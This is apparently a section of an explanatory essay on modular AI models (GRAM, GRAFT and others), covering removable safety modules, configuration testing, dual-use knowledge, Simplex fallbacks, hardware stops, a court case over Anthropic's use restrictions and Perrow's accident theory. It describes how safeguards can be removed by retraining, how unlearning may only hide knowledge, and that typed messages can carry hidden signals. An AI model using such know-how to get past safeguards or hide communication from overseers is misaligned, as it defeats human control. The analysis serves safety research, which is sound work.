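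The most basic hardware stop cuts the power through a separate circuit that the model's server can't access. It doesn't depend on any software on that server, and it clears the weights from an ordinary AI chip's memory. The files on disk and any weights built into the silicon remain, so the operator still has to control who can turn the power back on.

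## What operator access costs the system as a whole

Letting an operator change one part has drawbacks for the whole system. Developers can reduce these drawbacks, but usually by giving up some of the operator's access or some of the model's performance.

### Safeguards that someone can take out

The removable parts of a system may include the ones that keep it safe. Researchers have found that in some models, safety behaviour depends on a small share of the components. BAR, Ai2's method for combining experts, includes a separate expert for safety. A safeguard with a clear boundary is easier to test and repair, but damage in one place can disable the whole safeguard.

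A developer can avoid drawing that boundary by leaving the changes from fine-tuning spread through the weights when those changes act as a safeguard, as Lin and colleagues suggested. But a safeguard spread over billions of weights is hard to inspect or replace, so the developer loses the benefits of modularity.

Developers can also put several safeguards in different places. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that the company trains its models to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers to screen requests and answers. Suppose the refusals and the two classifiers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, one harmful request in a thousand would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). The true figure would probably be higher, because a disguise that fools one safeguard is more likely to fool the others.

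These layers depend on the developer running the model, because someone who downloads the weights can leave out the classifiers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weights models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

A capability that a model lacks, however, doesn't need to be guarded. AE Studio (2026), which led the work on GRAM, quotes its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, as saying that nobody can jailbreak a model (talk it past its safeguards) into revealing knowledge its weights haven't encoded. The best evidence for this comes from data filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens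 of such material, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. The study found no harm to unrelated abilities.

That attack used about 600 times as much text as the one on the larger GRAM models. Rosenblatt claims that GRAM's removal held up against simulated attackers. This is true of the attack that Roland and colleagues tried, but they describe the adversary in it as limited.

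The knowledge also has to be missing, not just hidden. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relies on one of these methods may not know that someone could still remove the safeguard.

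A user can also supply knowledge missing from the weights. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. In an online discussion of GRAM, a reader asked whether the method would still be useful once models can keep learning and work out missing knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues replied that it would, because the developer of a closed model can monitor what people put in the prompt, and because feeding in millions of tokens of virology takes extra computation. Developers can't monitor prompts this way when people run a model on their own computers.

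If a developer deletes an unwanted behaviour before release, for example by deleting GRAFT's forget adapter, the system doesn't need a safeguard that someone could later remove. But if the developer keeps the module for trusted users, the system again needs a safeguard to control who can switch it on.

### Every switch multiplies the testing

Each module that can be on or off doubles the number of configurations an operator might run. GRAM's four modules give 16, and twenty modules, the most that Roland and colleagues tried, give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If testing a configuration took an hour, testing all 1,048,576 on one machine would take about 120 years.

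GRAM reduces the work of producing configurations but not of checking them. Roland and colleagues' main results average five of the 16 configurations: the core alone, and the core with one module on at a time. Their test with all four modules on adds a sixth. That leaves ten configurations, all with two or three modules on.

Most operators would never need most of the configurations. A company might approve only four: the core alone for the public, virology for vaccine laboratories, cybersecurity for firms that defend networks, and nuclear physics for power-plant engineers. Its servers would reject any other combination, and attestation could help confirm which modules each server had loaded. The company would then need to test one configuration for each customer group instead of every possible combination.

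The operator also has to plan for emergencies. Suppose the company approves a fifth configuration with virology and cybersecurity both on, then discovers a flaw in the cybersecurity module. Switching that module off leaves only virology on, a configuration the company has already tested. But if it had approved a configuration with all twenty modules on, removing one could produce any of 20 new configurations, and removing two could produce any of 190 more. The operator could test all of these in advance, or return to the core alone whenever something goes wrong. The second option requires much less testing, but a fault in one module would leave every customer without any modules.

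Software testers often compromise by using pairwise testing, which covers a small set of configurations chosen so that every pair of switches appears in all four on/off combinations. Eight well-chosen configurations are enough for twenty switches. The six GRAM configurations already meet this standard for four modules. Pairwise testing would find a fault that always appears when virology and cybersecurity are on together, but it could miss one that appears only when nuclear physics is also off.

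The operator also has to test each configuration for dangerous abilities. Two modules that are harmless separately might be dangerous together, for example if one holds knowledge of laboratory methods and the other the skill to control laboratory equipment. Testing each module alone would miss this. An approved list helps here too, because the operator can examine a few combinations thoroughly instead of many superficially.

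### Knowledge with two uses

Removing a module can also take away useful abilities, because vaccine makers and weapon makers need some of the same knowledge. Suppose virology consisted of 100 facts, of which 60 help only vaccine makers, 10 help only weapon makers and 30 help both. If one module held all of virology, removing it would take 90 facts away from vaccine makers. A more precise module would hold only the 40 facts that help weapon makers, but removing it would still take away 30 that help vaccine makers. Keeping any of those 30 for vaccine makers would also leave them available to weapon makers.

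Real knowledge is harder to count, but removing a narrow part of it does seem to spare useful abilities. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. On a test of harmful capabilities, this reduced the model's margin above random guessing by 33%, while the model kept its beneficial abilities. For example, if guessing scores 25% and an unfiltered model scores 40%, the filtered model would score 35%.

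About two thirds of the advantage over guessing therefore remained. Some of it may have come from harmful documents that the classifier missed, which better filtering could remove. Some may also have come from ordinary science that helps answer the questions, and filtering that out would harm useful abilities.

A developer could leave the most widely useful part of the shared knowledge in the core and monitor its use, and put the more specialised part in a module for laboratories that need it. This compromise is harder in cybersecurity, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it.

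Removing knowledge may also weaken a safeguard that depends on it. A model that knows little virology might not recognise that a request about viruses is dangerous. The GRAM experiments measured how well models predict text, so they don't show whether this happens. A developer could avoid the problem by using two copies of the model, one with the virology module on to screen requests and one with it off to answer them.

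### Something to fall back on

Some systems can't lose a part while they are running. If an operator removes the model steering a vehicle, something else has to steer it. Control engineers have a design for this, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s.

A Simplex system runs a machine with a complex controller that engineers can't fully verify. It also has a simple controller that performs worse, but engineers can show that it will keep the machine safe if it takes over in time. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. A small, separate program monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves that region.

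For example, suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a wall, and the simple controller can only brake. The learned controller may continue as long as

d > v² ÷ (2a) + v · t

where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed, a is how quickly the brakes slow the car, and t is the time between checks. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that reduce the speed by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 400 ÷ 10 = 40 metres to stop. With ten checks per second, it could travel another 2 metres before the next check. The simple controller therefore has to take over at 42 metres, or slightly earlier if the car might accelerate between checks. It takes over even if the learned controller was about to steer safely around the wall.

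The operator can withdraw or replace the complex controller while the car is moving, because the car's safety doesn't depend on it. This is a good answer to the worry that removing a part will harm whatever relies on it, but only if the fallback is independent. A GRAM model with its modules off is a poor fallback for the complete model, because both use the same core and will fail if it is faulty.

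Somebody also has to know which states are recoverable. Physics provides the answer for a car, but there is no such equation for an AI agent halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database. Stopping the agent then might leave some records in both databases and others in neither. The operator could have the agent work in small steps that another program can undo, and withdraw modules only between steps. A model that only answers questions is easier to replace, since the fallback can be a person or a message that the service is unavailable.

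### Deciding what counts as dangerous

Someone has to control which users can access which parts of a model, and Roland and colleagues want that to depend on what users need and how far the developer trusts them. AI companies already reserve some models for vetted customers, but they give each approved account access to the whole model. A biosecurity laboratory that qualifies for the strongest model therefore also gets the model's hacking capabilities, while a user who doesn't qualify gets a weaker model for every task.

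With modules, the laboratory could have access to virology without the other abilities it doesn't need. Limiting access this way helps even when the laboratory is highly trusted, because a thief who steals its password gets only the abilities it had. Modules may also be profitable. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* quotes Fortune's suggestion that AI companies could sell one model with different abilities unlocked for different customers. A company might then lock some abilities because people will pay for them, not because they are dangerous.

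In July 2026, Rosenblatt argued for GRAM in the Wall Street Journal. According to AE Studio, he argued that refusals are "safety theater" because the knowledge remains in the weights. He wanted an American developer to build the world's most capable open-weights model and remove its dangerous capabilities before release. His examples of what GRAM could isolate included antisemitism as well as knowledge of biological weapons and cyberattacks.

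Critics asked who would define a dangerous capability and where the line would be. If developers can remove antisemitism, they might also remove arguments about climate policy or gender, or criticism of the government. Critics also objected that people can get dangerous knowledge from other sources, including unrestricted AI models, so removing it from a model would limit only Americans.

The experiments support part of the first objection. GRAM used the same steps to remove stories about alien encounters as it did to remove virology, so nothing in the method restricts it to weapons. A gap in knowledge can also be harder for users to notice than a refusal, because a model that never learned a subject may just give a vague or wrong answer.

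On the other hand, developers already make such choices when they filter training data or train a model to refuse. A published list of modules would make these choices easier to examine and, for models that the developer still runs, easier to reverse. If a developer deletes a module before releasing a model's weights, users can recover the knowledge only by training it back in.

Amodei's position partly answers both objections. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the tests should determine whether open models pose more risk and whether methods such as modular training reduce it. He agrees that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest. Tests could show how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, but somebody would still have to decide how much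 help is too much. Tests would be even less useful for deciding which political opinions a model should know about.

### A supplier's influence as a security risk

Customers may also worry that a supplier who controls a switch could use it against them. A US court considered a related fear in a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Pentagon). Anthropic refused to let the department use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in March 2026 it excluded Claude from its supply chain.

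Two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the relevant law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design, integrity or operation. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude in this sense by training it not to perform certain tasks, whether or not the company had a bad motive.

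Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important military operations to fail. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block uses that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed.

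Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court still found that Anthropic could influence the model, because it had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The law firm warns that this reasoning could apply to many other suppliers, such as a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

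The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that a contractor who openly and honestly enforces restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law is meant to cover. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic in a case about a parallel designation under a narrower law, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of reasons "slim".

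The appeals ruling may not be final. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

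The case was about restrictions in contracts and training, but removable modules could make the same dispute sharper, because a switch that the supplier can operate remotely is a much more direct form of influence than a possible update. Giving the customer sole control of the switch might not be enough under the majority's reasoning, because the supplier would still have trained the model and decided what went into each module.

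The two parties could also share control. Each would hold a key, and the server would change a module's setting only if both had signed the change. This would prevent either party from surprising the other, but it would also let either block an urgent correction. For a virology module in a public service, a more sensible rule would let either party switch the module off but require both to switch it on. A military customer would probably reject that rule because it fears an unexpected shutdown. It might accept a rule that lets the supplier withdraw a module only after giving notice, and only once a fallback that both have tested is ready.

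### Whether modules make accidents less likely

Switches, keys and fallbacks are extra parts that can fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however careful their operators are. The book grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

In Perrow's terms, a system has complex interactions if its parts affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little time to pause, improvise or substitute another part. Complex interactions let small faults combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling lets the result spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they follow from how the system works, not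 because they are frequent.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel had gone out because the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The operator of an AI system could make the same mistake if a panel that reads "virology: off" shows the setting the operator sent rather than the weights the chip is using.

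Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt. OpenAI's Control Room carries a similar but milder risk, since a fault in it could halt every job that depends on it.

Modules could make a system less prone to such accidents if their boundaries slow faults down and make them easier to see. For example, if separate components exchange typed messages, a purchase request can wait an hour for a manager to read it, and the manager can see a wrong amount in the message.

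While GRAM's modules are on, they feed into the shared calculation, at 8 × 4 = 32 places in the eight-layer, four-module model for children's stories. The next layer uses the result immediately, and nobody can read it or pause it. A fault in one module could therefore affect the answer as quickly as a fault anywhere else in the network. GRAM reduces one form of coupling, since its training can make the core work about equally well with a module on or off. This makes removal safer but does not contain a fault in a module that is in use.

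An operator could test whether modules help by adding the same amount of random error to one module and to an equally large group of weights in an ordinary model, then counting how many unrelated subjects got worse in each. The operator would also record failures caused by wrong settings, missing files and expired keys. If the modules kept few faults from spreading and the switches caused many, the design would have added interfaces without making the system more reliable.

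Keeping a module loaded only while someone needs it would also help. If a laboratory uses its virology module for two hours a day, the module is exposed to misuse for two hours instead of 24. But each time a module is loaded or unloaded, something can go wrong.

Perrow also argued that tightly coupled systems need quick, central decisions, while complex ones need people close to the problem who are free to investigate, so it is hard to decide who should be in charge of a system that is both. OpenAI's staff faced a similar problem in September, when they hesitated over whether to stop a run that a monitor had flagged. Clear stopping rules speed up the response but also cause more unnecessary stops.

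Other researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. Todd La Porte and his colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and often tightly coupled but have good safety records. They credited those records to constant training, backup staff and a culture in which junior people can halt an operation. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because it doesn't predict how soon an accident should happen. Even so, an operator can use Perrow's two properties to check a proposed module by asking whether it makes the system easier to understand and whether it gives people more time to respond.

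### Access, security and cost compared

Designs that give an operator more access generally need more protection around that access:

| Design | What the operator can change | Resistance to unauthorised change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | Which model each user gets | High, since an intruder has to find the missing knowledge and train it in | A full training run and a separate model for each set of abilities |
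| GRAM modules | Each subject, for each user | High if the operator has deleted every copy; low if one setting can switch a loaded module on | Up to 10% more active MLP weights, labelled data and tests of every approved configuration |
| GRAFT's forget adapter | A trained bad habit, once, before release | Uncertain, since new training could bring the habit back | Lower scores on some tasks |
| FlexOlmo experts | Each data owner's contribution | Depends on signed files; copies that others hold still work | One large expert per owner, and lower scores than joint training with more computation |
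| EMO experts | Which experts to load | Unknown, since the model may keep a subject without its main experts | Slightly lower scores |
| Engram table | Single rows or the whole table | Depends on signed files; one altered shared table affects every server | About 2–8% lower speed in tests |
| Text databases and notes | Every entry | Low, since outsiders may be able to plant text, though people can read and correct it | Missed searches and space in the prompt |
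| Components with typed messages | Each component and each rule | Moderate, since checks can block bad messages but valid ones can carry hidden signals | Possibly lower performance |
| Simplex controllers | The complex controller, even during operation | High for the fallback if it runs on separate hardware | A second controller that performs less well |
| Weights fixed in silicon | Adapters and a few settings | Very high for the built-in weights | A new chip, and about two months' wait, for each correction |
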